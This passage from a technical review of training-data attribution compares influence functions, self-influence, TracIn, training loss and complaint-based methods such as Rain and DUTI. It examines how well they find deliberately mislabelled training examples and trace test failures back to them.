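| "Concentric" data, decision trees | Random | 0.18 | 0.09 → 0.10 → 0.10 |

The identification score is hard to interpret because the paper defines it as precision in one place and recall in another. It also gives the 0.38 as 34% in the text. A score of 1.00 can't mean that precision and recall were both perfect, because flipping exactly the injected errors would have restored the clean data, and the trees' error on the film reviews would have returned to 0.18 instead of 0.21.

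The low scores on the concentric data are the most informative result. Logistic regression misclassified 47% of that data before anyone added noise, little better than guessing, and 49% afterwards. Chakarov and colleagues explain that the added errors were indistinguishable from the noise already there. Few new misclassifications appeared, so a method that looks for changes in the outcome had too little signal. The score of 0.11 is about what random guessing would give.

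A low score may not mean the method failed. If 200 flipped labels hardly change the classifier, most of them are altered but nearly harmless, and there is no reason for a method that looks for causes of failure to rank them first. Each one it ranks low still counts as a miss against the corruption record. Existing noise can't fully explain the low scores, because the decision trees scored only 0.38 on the two clusters, which were cleanly separated. In all three of the lowest-scoring cases, the injected noise raised the error by only one or two percentage points. But a small rise in error doesn't reliably predict a low score, since logistic regression scored 0.93 on the two clusters after a rise of two points.

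The causes of misclassification were easier to find when there were more misclassified test points to explain. On the film reviews, adding 18 more of these points raised the precision of PSI with logistic regression from 0.45 to 0.54. Flipping more labels lowered validation error at first, but the error began to rise again once the experimenters flipped labels whose probability of sufficiency was below 0.28.

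### Deleting, relabelling and replacing

Leave-one-out deletes a training example, while the probability of sufficiency is based on changing its label. An experimenter could also keep the label and replace the image, for instance by restoring an image that they had damaged. Each intervention defines "cause" differently, so the same example can be a cause under one but not another.

If the images just beyond the first test 7's five neighbours were genuine 1s instead of 7s, deleting all four mislabelled images would bring in four genuine 1s. The vote would still be four to one against 7, and the error would remain. Correcting the labels of any two of the mislabelled images would give three votes for 7 and remove the error. The mislabelled images therefore caused the failure by the relabelling standard but not by the deletion standard.

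The disagreement can be just as sharp for damaged images. Suppose the experimenter covers a training 7 with so many specks that it is no longer close to any test image. Deleting it changes nothing, so it has no influence. But restoring the original puts a correct 7 back near some test 7, where it may displace a 1 and turn a three-to-two vote for 1 into a three-to-two vote for 7. In that case, the alteration caused the failure by removing a good example, which a method based on deletion cannot detect.

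Influence functions can estimate any of these interventions. Koh and Liang treat a replacement as moving weight from the old example $z$ to the new one $z'$, so the estimated change in test loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{n}\left[\mathcal{I}(z', z_{\text{test}}) - \mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})\right].$$

The second term is the estimated effect of deleting $z$, and the first is the effect of adding $z'$. For logistic regression with two classes, the two estimates are related in a simple way. If the model gives probability $p$ to the wrong label that an example carries, then

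$$\text{estimated effect of deletion} = (1-p) \times \text{estimated effect of relabelling}.$$

This follows from the gradient of the loss, which is proportional to $1-p$ for the wrong label and to $p$, in the opposite direction, for the right one. Relabelling replaces the first gradient with the second, so the gradient changes by the sum of their magnitudes, which always equals the magnitude of the input. When the model has learned a wrong label so well that $p$ is 0.95, deletion appears to have only a twentieth of the effect of relabelling.

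The two rankings can therefore differ. Suppose relabelling example A would lower the test loss by 1 unit and relabelling example B would lower it by 0.2, and that $p$ is 0.95 for A and 0.3 for B. The estimated effects of deletion are then 0.05 for A and 0.14 for B, so B ranks first for deletion although A ranks first for relabelling.

Two papers make the comparison on real data. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal flips a given prediction. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, do the same for relabelling, using logistic regression on loan records and several kinds of text. On clean loan data, flipping a prediction took an average of 67 relabelled examples or 440 deleted ones. They then flipped 30% of the training labels and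 looked for sets that would reverse the resulting test errors:

| Data with 30% flipped labels | Intervention | Flipped examples in the set | Unaltered examples in the set | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan records | Deletion | 45.6 | 27.0 | 63% |
| Loan records | Relabelling | 11.6 | 22.9 | 34% |
| Film reviews | Deletion | 1.8 | 2.1 | 46% |
| Film reviews | Relabelling | 0.8 | 1.3 | 38% |
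| Hate speech | Deletion | 104.2 | 21.0 | 83% |
| Hate speech | Relabelling | 55.8 | 8.2 | 87% |

The deletion rows use the better of two algorithms. On the loan records, the relabelling sets were less than half the size of the deletion sets, but about two thirds of the examples in them were unaltered. Scored against the corruption record, the relabelling sets were barely better than examples picked at random. But those unaltered examples should not all be counted as causes of the error. Relabelling a correct example introduces a new mistake, which can cancel an old one, so a set that flips a prediction need not contain the examples that caused the error. The sets are also estimates. When the experimenters relabelled them and retrained, the prediction flipped in 51% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset and features.

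### When single effects do not add up

Removing the four images together corrects the prediction for the first 7 in the test set, but their leave-one-out effects sum to zero, so additive scores miss the cause of the error. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes this as a general pattern in which related examples have a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

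Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give an exact formula for linear regression. It uses an example's leverage $h$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted line at that point depends on the point's own label. If the training set contains $c$ identical copies of an example, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch},$$

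which is always greater than $c$ when there are at least two copies. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.05, removing all ten has 19 times the effect of removing one. With a leverage of 0.09 it has 91 times the effect. While nine copies remain, they hold the line nearly in place.

Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, where removing two examples together has a smaller effect than removing one of them, even though each has a large positive effect when removed alone. Either can make an additive ranking pick the wrong group in linear regression, even when every individual effect is exactly right.

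The loss adds a second source of interaction. Even if the parameter changes from removing two examples simply add up, the loss is curved, so its changes do not. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples,

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,u_i^{\top} H_f\, u_j,$$

where $u_i/n$ is the estimated parameter change from removing example $i$ and $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss. The term is typically positive when the two examples push the model in similar directions. For near-duplicate harmful examples, this makes the predicted benefit of removing all of them smaller than the sum, the opposite of amplification. So a plain sum can be too low or too high, depending on whether the parameters or the loss contribute more to the interaction.

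In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed 1,700 groups of training examples from each of five datasets, including MNIST, and retrained. The groups contained 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. The summed influences mostly underestimated the actual effects but ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) partly explains this by showing that, averaged over random training sets, the effect of deleting a group equals the sum of the individual influences plus a residual.

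The result is less reassuring for neural networks. Koh and colleagues tested only logistic regression (multi-class for MNIST) and constructed counterexamples showing that the correlation need not hold. The hundredfold range of group sizes probably also raised the correlation, since larger groups tend to have larger effects. Heo and colleagues deliberately chose groups of similar examples and tested both networks and linear models, on data that included MNIST and CIFAR-10. Summed influence still ranked the MNIST groups well, but its correlation with retraining results fell to nearly zero on the harder combinations of dataset and model. Adding the pairwise term improved the correlation in all six combinations, by up to 0.67.

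Class-dependent label noise produces groups of similar examples. A cluster of sevens mislabelled as 1 may cause most of the failures even though each member has a smaller individual effect than some isolated odd image. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) calls the members of such a cluster masked, and shows the problem with a line fitted to five points, where the point with the largest individual effect is not in the set of three whose removal changes the slope most.

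Recomputing the scores after each removal helps in some cases, as Hu and colleagues found for linear models and neural networks, but it does not help with these five points. The search first removes the point with the most individual influence and can never put it back. In the nearest-neighbour example, a search guided by the prediction would have no basis for choosing a first point, because removing any one point leaves the prediction unchanged. A search guided by the vote share would first remove one of the four mislabelled neighbours and correct the error with its second removal.

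## Finding mislabelled images by self-influence and by training loss

The most common test with injected noise uses only the training set. The experimenter flips about 10% of the labels, trains a classifier, ranks the training examples by self-influence and counts how many mislabelled examples are near the top. The experimenter doesn't need a failure set, because self-influence measures each training example's influence on itself.

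Self-influence estimates how much worse the classifier would do on an example if that example had not been in the training set. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the difference is tiny, since the classifier can learn the same thing from thousands of other cat pictures. If the picture is labelled "dog", few similar pictures support that label, so without this one the classifier would probably give "dog" a much lower probability. The influence formula makes self-influence negative, because extra weight on an example lowers its own loss. Papers usually rank examples by the absolute value, so a high score means a strong effect.

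### Tests from 2017 to 2025

Koh and Liang ran the test in 2017 using logistic regression on the words in 4,147 training emails. They simulated a reviewer who works down a ranking and corrects every flipped label. Ranking by self-influence uncovered the flips sooner than checking the emails with the highest training loss first or checking emails at random. They give the results only as curves, so it is hard to tell how much sooner.

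By 2020 researchers were also using the test on image classifiers. The TracIn paper of that year took it from Koh and Liang and from earlier work on representer points, a method that writes a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples. TracIn's starting point is that a training step on one example changes the loss on every other example, and it credits the change to the example used in that step. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out that the exact version assumes training on one example at a time, which would be far too slow. The practical version relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. With $\theta_i$ for the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ for the step size,

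$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_i \eta_i\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta_i).$$

A positive value means that training on $z$ lowered the loss on $z'$. For self-influence, $z$ and $z'$ are the same, so the score is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* tests TracIn on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class that a network trained on the correct labels scored highest. The experimenters trained a 56-layer network on the altered data for 270 epochs and computed gradients for its last layer only, at every thirtieth checkpoint. TracIn found more than 80% of the changed labels in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points each found less than half. Correcting the labels that TracIn found also raised test accuracy more than correcting those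 found by the other two methods.

The MNIST experiment used a smaller network, with 240,000 parameters, which made it possible to include all of its layers. TracIn again outperformed both other methods, though the paper shows this only as curves. Tracing every training step found the mislabelled images slightly faster than using checkpoints.

*Integrated Influence* (August 2025) flipped 10% of the labels among 1,000 images and reported the AUROC of self-influence for four methods. The four include TRAK, which compresses the gradients by random projection, and the paper's own method, which adds up influence along a path from altered labels back to the recorded ones.

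| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.869 | ran out of memory |
| TracIn | 0.853 | 0.677 |
| TRAK | 0.866 | 0.728 |
| Integrated Influence | 0.885 | 0.736 |

With only 100 flips, a score near 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the MNIST results barely distinguish the methods. Scores are lower on CIFAR-10, as expected, because a network trained on about a hundred images per class learns CIFAR-10 poorly. It presumably gives many correct labels a low probability too, so the flipped labels stand out less.

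*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, also from August 2025, describes a similar test with 10% of the labels randomly flipped, and again gives the results only as curves. It also ranks the unaltered MNIST training set by self-influence and classes 16 of the top 20 images as mislabelled or ambiguous, including 3s that look more like cursive 8s. A test with injected flips would count all 16 as false alarms.

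### Why a flipped label stands out

The last layer of a network takes a list of numbers describing the image, called features, and turns them into class probabilities. Write $h$ for the features, $p$ for the probabilities and $e_y$ for the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, give the gradient of the loss for this layer: the slope for each weight is one entry of $p - e_y$ times one entry of $h$. The squared length of the whole gradient is therefore a product of two squared lengths. With curvature ignored, this is the self-influence:

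$$\text{self-influence} = \lVert p - e_y \rVert^2 \times \lVert h \rVert^2.$$

The left-hand term is the squared gap between the prediction and the label. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.9 for "cat", 0.05 for "dog" and 0.05 for "frog". With the correct label, the squared gap is

$$(0.9-1)^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.015.$$

If the label is "dog" instead, it is

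$$0.9^2 + (0.05-1)^2 + 0.05^2 = 1.715,$$

more than a hundred times as large. The features do not depend on the label, so self-influence rises by the same ratio. But the training loss rises too, from $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ to $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$, and it takes much less work to compute.

With two classes, the squared gap and the loss always rank the training examples in the same order. The squared gap is then $2(1-p_y)^2$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the recorded label, so it rises whenever the loss rises. With more classes the rankings can differ, mostly for images that the classifier gets badly wrong, because the squared gap cannot exceed 2 while the loss has no upper limit.

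Any other disagreement comes from the features. Take a correctly labelled but difficult image, with probability 0.5 for its label and 0.5 for one other class, and a flipped image with 0.1 for its label and 0.9 for the true class. If the squared feature lengths are 40 and 10, the results are as follows:

| Image | Squared gap | Squared feature length | Self-influence | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
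| Difficult, correct label | 0.50 | 40 | 20.0 | 0.69 |
| Flipped label | 1.62 | 10 | 16.2 | 2.30 |

Self-influence ranks the difficult image first, and the loss ranks the flipped one first.

Curvature adds something that the loss lacks. For the logistic regression that Koh and Liang used on the spam emails, their formula gives a self-influence of

$$(1-p_y)^2 \; x^\top H^{-1} x,$$

where $x$ represents the words in the email. The term $(1-p_y)^2$ ranks the emails exactly as the loss does. So the whole advantage of self-influence over loss in their test must come from $x^\top H^{-1}x$, which is large when an email's combination of words is rare in the training data. The other emails then put up little resistance, and the model can bend to fit a wrong label. This is a real piece of information about influence, although it concerns only how easily the model can fit the email itself.

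### What happens once the network has memorised the flip

With enough training, a large network can learn to predict almost every wrong label. The gap between prediction and label then closes, and both signals disappear. The table compares the cat labelled "dog" with a correctly labelled cat at three checkpoints. For the mislabelled cat, the predicted probability of "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.01.

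| Checkpoint | Flipped: probability of its label | Flipped: squared gap | Flipped: loss | Correct: probability of its label | Correct: squared gap | Correct: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 1.715 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.140 | 0.36 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.555 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.015 | 0.11 |
| Final | 0.98 | 0.0006 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 2.27 | 3.81 | | 0.16 | 0.48 |

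The two images are indistinguishable at the final checkpoint, but their totals still differ because TracIn adds up gradients from earlier in training. The TracIn paper recommends using checkpoints from the period when the loss is falling steadily, since the loss fluctuates at the very start and the gradients are too small to add much after convergence. In its MNIST experiments, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training were closer to those from tracing every step than scores from the last checkpoint were. Different checkpoints also reveal different mislabelled images. On CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and the 150th revealed more mislabelled trucks.

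This casts some doubt on TracIn's large lead on CIFAR-10. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the altered training set, so it must have memorised at least 96% of the flipped labels. Influence functions and representer points use only the finished network, when most of the signal for detecting the flips had disappeared, while TracIn could use checkpoints from before that. Summing the loss over the same checkpoints might have worked just as well, as it does in the table. The paper doesn't include this baseline, though it acknowledges in a footnote that there may be ways to detect mislabelled examples without any notion of influence.

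The actual leave-one-out effect remains large even when the gradient vanishes. If the experimenter removed the memorised image and retrained from scratch, the network would probably give "dog" a probability near 0.05 again, and the loss on that label would rise from 0.02 to about 3. A gradient taken at the end of training captures almost none of this change. *Integrated Influence* makes the general point that influence functions give no credit to an example the model fits perfectly.

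Correcting for curvature helps only a little. In a two-class logistic model that has memorised an example through features no other example shares, the estimated effect of removing the example on its own loss is $(1-p_y)/p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the example's label. This is still only 0.02 when $p_y$ is 0.98.

After a network memorises a flipped label, the direction of that image's gradient can still show some trace of the flip. Bathula and Joshi trained networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images after flipping half of the labels. They measured the effective rank of the last-layer gradients, roughly the number of independent directions over which the gradients spread. The effective rank rose while the network was memorising the flipped labels and fell afterwards. They then scored each image by how much the effective rank dropped when they left out that image's gradient,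 which requires no retraining.

At the peak, flips made up 95% of the 100 highest-scoring images for an 18-layer convolutional network and 69% for a vision transformer, compared with about 50% by chance. In a separate check on the convolutional network, the average score was 0.075 for flips the network had already memorised, 0.005 for ordinary correctly labelled images, and slightly below zero for correctly labelled images with a high loss. So the score was high for flips that a ranking by loss would have missed, and low for difficult images that such a ranking would have flagged.

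It did much worse over the whole ranking, with an AUROC of only 0.68 for the convolutional network. The signal also weakened later in training. Shrinking gradients cannot fully explain this, because the effective rank stays the same if all the gradients shrink by the same factor.

### Training loss as a rival

Training loss and self-influence have so much in common that loss alone may be enough to find flipped labels. Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, compared a ranking by training loss with several rankings by influence. They used three time-series datasets rather than images: a synthetic set for detecting anomalies, recorded pen movements for 20 characters, and a two-class set called FordB. They flipped 10%, 25% or 50% of the labels. The table gives the percentage of flipped labels that each ranking found when the number of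 examples inspected equalled the number of flipped labels.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Model accuracy | Found by training loss | Found by best influence variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 10% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 84.4% |
| Characters | 10% | 94.8% | 87.7% | 81.2% |
| FordB | 10% | 66.6% | 70.9% | 45.7% |
| Anomalies | 25% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Characters | 25% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 70.7% |
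| FordB | 25% | 59.8% | 75.3% | 58.2% |
| Anomalies | 50% | 17.0% | 16.9% | 83.1% |
| Characters | 50% | 88.4% | 95.8% | 91.2% |
| FordB | 50% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 51.4% |

Training loss clearly outperformed self-influence in seven of the nine rows, even though the table reports only the best of six self-influence variants in each row. Someone cleaning real data would have to choose a variant in advance.

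The one large win for influence came from starting at the right end of the ranked list. A two-class model with 17% accuracy has learned the two classes in reverse. Its predictions match most of the flipped labels and few of the correct ones, so the correct labels have the higher loss. Starting from the lowest loss would have found 83.1% of the flips, exactly as many as the best influence variant. The influence variants that started from the right end here were not the best ones at lower noise rates.

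Mercier and colleagues also found reasons not to rely on loss alone. Of 13 flips they examined individually, loss found 11 and representer points found only two, including one that every other method missed. Combining loss with an influence ranking raised the share of flips found on the character data from 87.7% to 89.9%. They add that finding the most flips may not produce the best classifier, because some flips do more damage than others.

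Their experiment does not settle whether loss or self-influence is better at finding mislabelled images, because the influence variants appear to measure effects on a whole class or the whole dataset, not on the example itself. These variants may have done worse partly because a wrong label always conflicts with the model's prediction for its own image but need not have much effect elsewhere. Koh and Liang compared loss with self-influence and found self-influence better, but they used emails and a linear model.

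For neural networks, self-influence has shown no clear advantage over loss. In the tests by Li, Fan and colleagues, the two did about equally well on the noisiest human-made labels once the networks had memorised them. Bathula and Joshi note that in some settings loss and the network's confidence beat their own gradient-based score over the whole ranking. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* favours self-influence over loss for its theoretical grounding, but reports no comparison between them. A serious weakness of loss is that it can miss labels flipped according to a rule when the classifier learns that rule.

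Without a loss baseline, a detection score therefore gives little evidence about whether influence was necessary. An attribution method with an AUROC of 0.87 on MNIST may do no better than sorting the images by loss. The comparison would require almost no extra computation, because an ordinary evaluation of the training set already provides the loss.

### Finding flips without measuring influence

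In a more extreme test, *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (September 2025) computed self-influence on untrained models with random parameters. It flipped 10% of the labels among 1,000 examples and tried three set-ups: logistic regression on MNIST, a three-layer network on MNIST, and a nine-layer network on the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. TRAK, influence functions and TracIn all scored above the chance level of 0.5, while representer points stayed close to it. TRAK did best, and it improved with averaging over more random models. The paper reports the scores only in a chart.

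An untrained model has no obvious way to find flipped labels. If it gives all ten digits the same probability, the squared gap is 0.9 and the loss is 2.3 for every image, whatever the label. Neither the loss nor the length of the last-layer gradient then indicates which labels are wrong.

TRAK also compares each example's gradient with the gradients of all the others, so an image whose label differs from those of similar images can stand out before any training. This is a plausible explanation for TRAK's result, though the experiments do not test it.

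Training examples cannot have influenced the behaviour of an untrained model, so a method can score above chance on flipped labels merely by detecting that an image and its label do not match. But the same experimenters also calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares a method's predicted outputs for models trained on random subsets with those models' actual outputs. TRAK, influence functions and TracIn also had positive LDS values when applied to untrained models, so their scores carried some information about what training would do.

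Conversely, there is evidence that a method can be useful for finding flipped labels but wrong about the effects of retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) observe that influence estimates for neural networks often match leave-one-out retraining poorly. They explain that researchers therefore often evaluate influence functions by how many corrupted examples they recover. They object that this indirect signal makes the estimates hard to improve because it does not show which part of the calculation went wrong.

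Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how a network would change if it stopped fitting one example while its predictions stayed close to what they were. They expect this estimate to help find mislabelled examples too. If they are right, influence functions could succeed at finding flipped labels and still predict poorly what happens when someone deletes an image and retrains the network.

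Ranking images by training loss can put those with randomly flipped labels first, and often does so better than ranking by influence. The fourth premise, that a method can rank the altered examples first only by measuring influence, is therefore false for this kind of noise.

### Effects on other images

Self-influence also leaves out most of what an attribution method is supposed to measure. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a table of each image's effect on the loss for every training image would have 2.5 billion entries. Self-influence supplies only the 50,000 on the diagonal, which are the effects of each image on its own loss, and the test with flipped labels checks only their order. Cause identification depends on effects on test images, which the table does not include.

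The diagonal does set a limit on the other entries. With curvature ignored and a single checkpoint, the influence of a training image on a test image is

$$\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{test}} \rVert \cos\alpha,$$

where $g$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ are the two gradients and $\alpha$ is the angle between them. Self-influence is $\lVert g \rVert^2$. An image with very low self-influence therefore has a short gradient and cannot have a large estimated effect on anything. But an image with high self-influence may have a large effect on a given test image or none, and the effect may be helpful or harmful. All of that depends on the angle.

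Suppose a bug replaced every training gradient with a randomly oriented vector of the same length. Self-influence would not change, so the ranking and its precision, recall and AUROC would stay the same. But the estimated effects of training images on test images would be meaningless. A high score on the flipped-label test shows that a method can detect labels that conflict with what the classifier has learned, which is useful for cleaning data. It is not evidence that the method can rank training images by their effect on other images.

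The two rankings can even be in opposite orders. An isolated flip has little effect on other images, so the classifier keeps predicting the true class for similar images and the flip stands out. A large group of similar flips changes the classifier's predictions for all images of that kind, which makes each flip less surprising.

Suppose so many crossed sevens in the training set are labelled 1 that the classifier gives every crossed seven a probability of 0.6 for 1 and 0.4 for 7. It therefore misreads crossed sevens in the test set. A mislabelled crossed seven has a squared gap of 0.32 and a loss of 0.51, while a correctly labelled one has a squared gap of 0.72 and a loss of 0.92. If their feature vectors have similar lengths, both self-influence and training loss rank the correctly labelled sevens as more suspicious than the mislabelled ones that caused the errors.

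## Tracing test failures back to mislabelled images

Self-influence and training loss both miss the mislabelled crossed sevens because neither uses test errors. Cause identification starts from those errors, in this case the crossed sevens in the test set that the model classifies as ones.

In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) observe that systematic errors are hard to detect because the data look self-consistent. Their method, DUTI, uses a few trusted items whose labels an expert has checked. It looks for the smallest change to the training labels that would make a retrained model classify the trusted items correctly, and flags every example whose label it changed.

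"Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items" (DUTI) imitated an annotator with poor eyesight by blurring 400 digit images, having a neural network label the blurred copies, and attaching those labels to the sharp originals. This made 133 labels wrong. With 160 trusted images, DUTI and influence functions were both good at finding the wrong labels, and DUTI was slightly better. DUTI also proposed the right correction for more than half of the 133 in fewer than 200 attempts.

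A smaller test shows how much the results depend on which errors are known. The test used 100 points along a sine wave, with the 24 points of the second peak flipped upside down. Each method received three trusted points near one side of that peak. Influence functions flagged only points close to the trusted ones and missed half of the errors, while DUTI flagged points across the whole peak.

### Starting from a complaint

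Checking individual predictions takes work, and people often notice only that a total looks wrong. Wu and colleagues built a system called Rain for this situation. A user runs a database query that depends on a classifier's predictions, sees a wrong result, and files a complaint stating what the result should have been. For example, the query might count 600 ones in a batch of images that contains 1,100.

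The influence formula needs something with a gradient, and a count of yes-or-no predictions has none. Rain therefore replaces each prediction with a probability. If $p_i(\theta)$ is the probability that image $i$ is a 1 and $X$ is the count the user expects, the size of the complaint is

$$q(\theta) = \Big(\sum_i p_i(\theta) - X\Big)^2.$$

Putting $q$ in the place of the test loss gives each training example the score

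$$-\nabla_\theta q(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A large positive score means that removing $z$ should bring the count closer to $X$. Rain removes the ten highest-scoring examples, retrains the model, rescores the remaining examples, and repeats.

The main MNIST tests used 10,000 training images and a linear classifier, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the images of the digit 1 relabelled as 7. One query counted the pairs of images, one from each of two sets, that the classifier labelled as the same digit. The first set contained only the digits 1 to 5 and the second only 6 to 9 and 0, so the correct count was zero. But if the classifier labels a 1 in the first set as a 7, that image forms a false match with every 7 in the second.

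Wu and colleagues then made the complaint more ambiguous by moving some of the ones into the second set, so that some matches were correct. With about a quarter of the ones moved, the right count was 829 × 296 = 245,384, and the classifier gave 1,044,470. The complaint says that the count is too high without saying which pairs are wrong, and a classifier could also lower the count by failing to match real pairs of ones. With half of the training ones relabelled, the areas under the corruption-recall curve were as follows:

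| Share of ones moved | Ranking by effect on the complaint | Ranking by training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.78 | about 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.57 | about 0.24 |
| 35% | 0.48 | about 0.24 |

Picking at random from the images labelled 7 is a fairer baseline than a random order of the whole sample, which would score about 0.05. It requires knowing only that the problem is among the images with that label. If the sample has the usual mix of digits, about 1,600 images are labelled 7 and 560 of those are flipped, so this baseline would score about 0.35. Ranking by loss beat the random order but scored below this baseline. Ranking by the complaint scored much higher than the baseline when the complaint was clear, and only moderately higher when it was most ambiguous.

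Wu and colleagues left self-influence out of the MNIST comparison after it took over 40 seconds per round and did poorly on other data. The first of those datasets pairs publication records, and the classifier decides whether both describe the same publication. With half of the "match" labels changed to "no match", self-influence scored 0.30, training loss 0.35 and the complaint 0.99. On emails relabelled as spam because they contained a certain word, the complaint scored only 0.12 for "http" and 0.40 for "deal", which was still better than training loss (0.02 for both words) and self-influence (0.05 and 0.17).

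When only 10% of the ones were mislabelled as sevens, a single complaint about the total number of ones scored close to 1, whereas more than 200 individually corrected predictions scored about 0.87. The stated total did not have to be exact, but complaining that the count was too high when it was too low ruined the ranking. Rain also worked on a small convolutional network, though slightly less well than on the linear classifier.

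### Why systematic flips stop looking unusual

The experimenter chose the flipped ones at random, so they look like all the other ones and the classifier has no means of telling them apart. If a share $f$ of the ones carry the label 7, the best it can do is to give every 1 a probability of $f$ for 7 and $1-f$ for 1. The loss is then $-\ln f$ on a flipped 1 and $-\ln(1-f)$ on a correctly labelled one:

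| Share of ones labelled 7 | Loss on a flipped 1 | Loss on a correctly labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 |

At 10% label noise, the loss easily separates mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones. At 50% it cannot separate them, and at 70% it ranks the correctly labelled images as more suspicious.

Using a misclassified test image avoids this problem. If the classifier reads a 1 as a 7, every flipped 1 in the training set reinforces the error by raising the probability of 7 for similar images, while every correctly labelled 1 lowers that probability, whatever the value of $f$. The sign of the influence therefore still separates flipped from correctly labelled 1s when the size of the loss does not.

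Wu and colleagues prove a related result for flips that share features with each other but with nothing else in the training set. They consider a two-class logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, and show that the loss and the self-influence of the flipped examples both fall to zero as their number grows. The simplest case has $K$ identical flips that depend on one parameter $t$, with a penalty of $t^2$. Training then minimises

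$$K\ln(1+e^{-t}) + t^2,$$

and it settles where $K(1-p) = 2t$, with $p$ the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. With one flip, the loss on it is 0.59. With ten flips it is 0.27 on each, with a hundred 0.06, and with a thousand 0.009. Each additional copy makes it more worthwhile to pay the penalty for a larger $t$, which fits all the copies better.

In the same setting, a single misclassified test image with those features gives every example with a flipped label a positive influence and every clean example zero influence, so ranking by influence puts all the flipped examples first. The proof requires that the clean examples have nothing in common with the flipped ones. This is never quite true of images, so the lower scores on MNIST are a better guide to what to expect in practice.

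### The failure score

Tanno and colleagues start from the misclassified test images themselves. Their derivation uses a probability distribution over parameters instead of a single trained network, with more weight on parameters that fit the training set $D$ well. The probability of the correct answers on the failure set $\mathcal{F}$, written $p(\mathcal{F}\mid D)$, is an average over that distribution. The failure score of a group $C$ of training examples is the gain in log probability when the group is deleted:

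$$r(C) = \log p(\mathcal{F}\mid D\setminus C) - \log p(\mathcal{F}\mid D).$$

A score of 2 means that without $C$ the correct answers, taken together, would be $e^2$ or about 7.4 times as probable.

Calculating this directly would take a new distribution for every group. Three steps avoid that:

1. The model treats training examples as independent once the parameters are given, so deleting $C$ is the same as dividing by its likelihood: $p(\theta\mid D\setminus C) \propto p(\theta\mid D)/p(C\mid\theta)$.

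2. Averaging the probability of the failures over this new distribution, and dividing by a constant so that the weights sum to one, gives
$$p(\mathcal{F}\mid D\setminus C) = \frac{\int p(\mathcal{F}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,/\,p(C\mid\theta)\;d\theta}{\int p(\theta\mid D)\,/\,p(C\mid\theta)\;d\theta}.$$

3. By Bayes' rule, $p(\mathcal{F}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)$ equals $p(\mathcal{F}\mid D)\,p(\theta\mid D,\mathcal{F})$. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives
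$$r(C) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D,\mathcal{F}}\!\left[\frac{1}{p(C\mid\theta)}\right] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\!\left[\frac{1}{p(C\mid\theta)}\right].$$

The formula now uses only the original distribution and one that has also learned the correct answers to the failures. It no longer includes the distribution after deletion, so one update of the model on the failures is enough for every possible group of training examples. The method is to train the model on the correct answers to the failures and check which training examples become less probable, instead of deleting training examples and checking the failures. For example, a 1 labelled 7 becomes less probable once the model has learned to read ones correctly.

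### From groups to single examples

To score examples one at a time, Tanno and colleagues expand each logarithm as a series in $\log p(C\mid\theta)$ and keep only the first term. Each member $z$ of a group then contributes

$$\hat r(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big[\log p(z\mid\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D,\mathcal{F}}\big[\log p(z\mid\theta)\big].$$

The approximation drops the next term in the series, which is half the difference between two variances of $\log p(C\mid\theta)$. These variances include the covariances between members of the group, so dropping the term also discards joint effects. A large cluster of flips can still rank high, because each flip conflicts with the failures. But the scores do not measure how many flips must be removed before the failures disappear.

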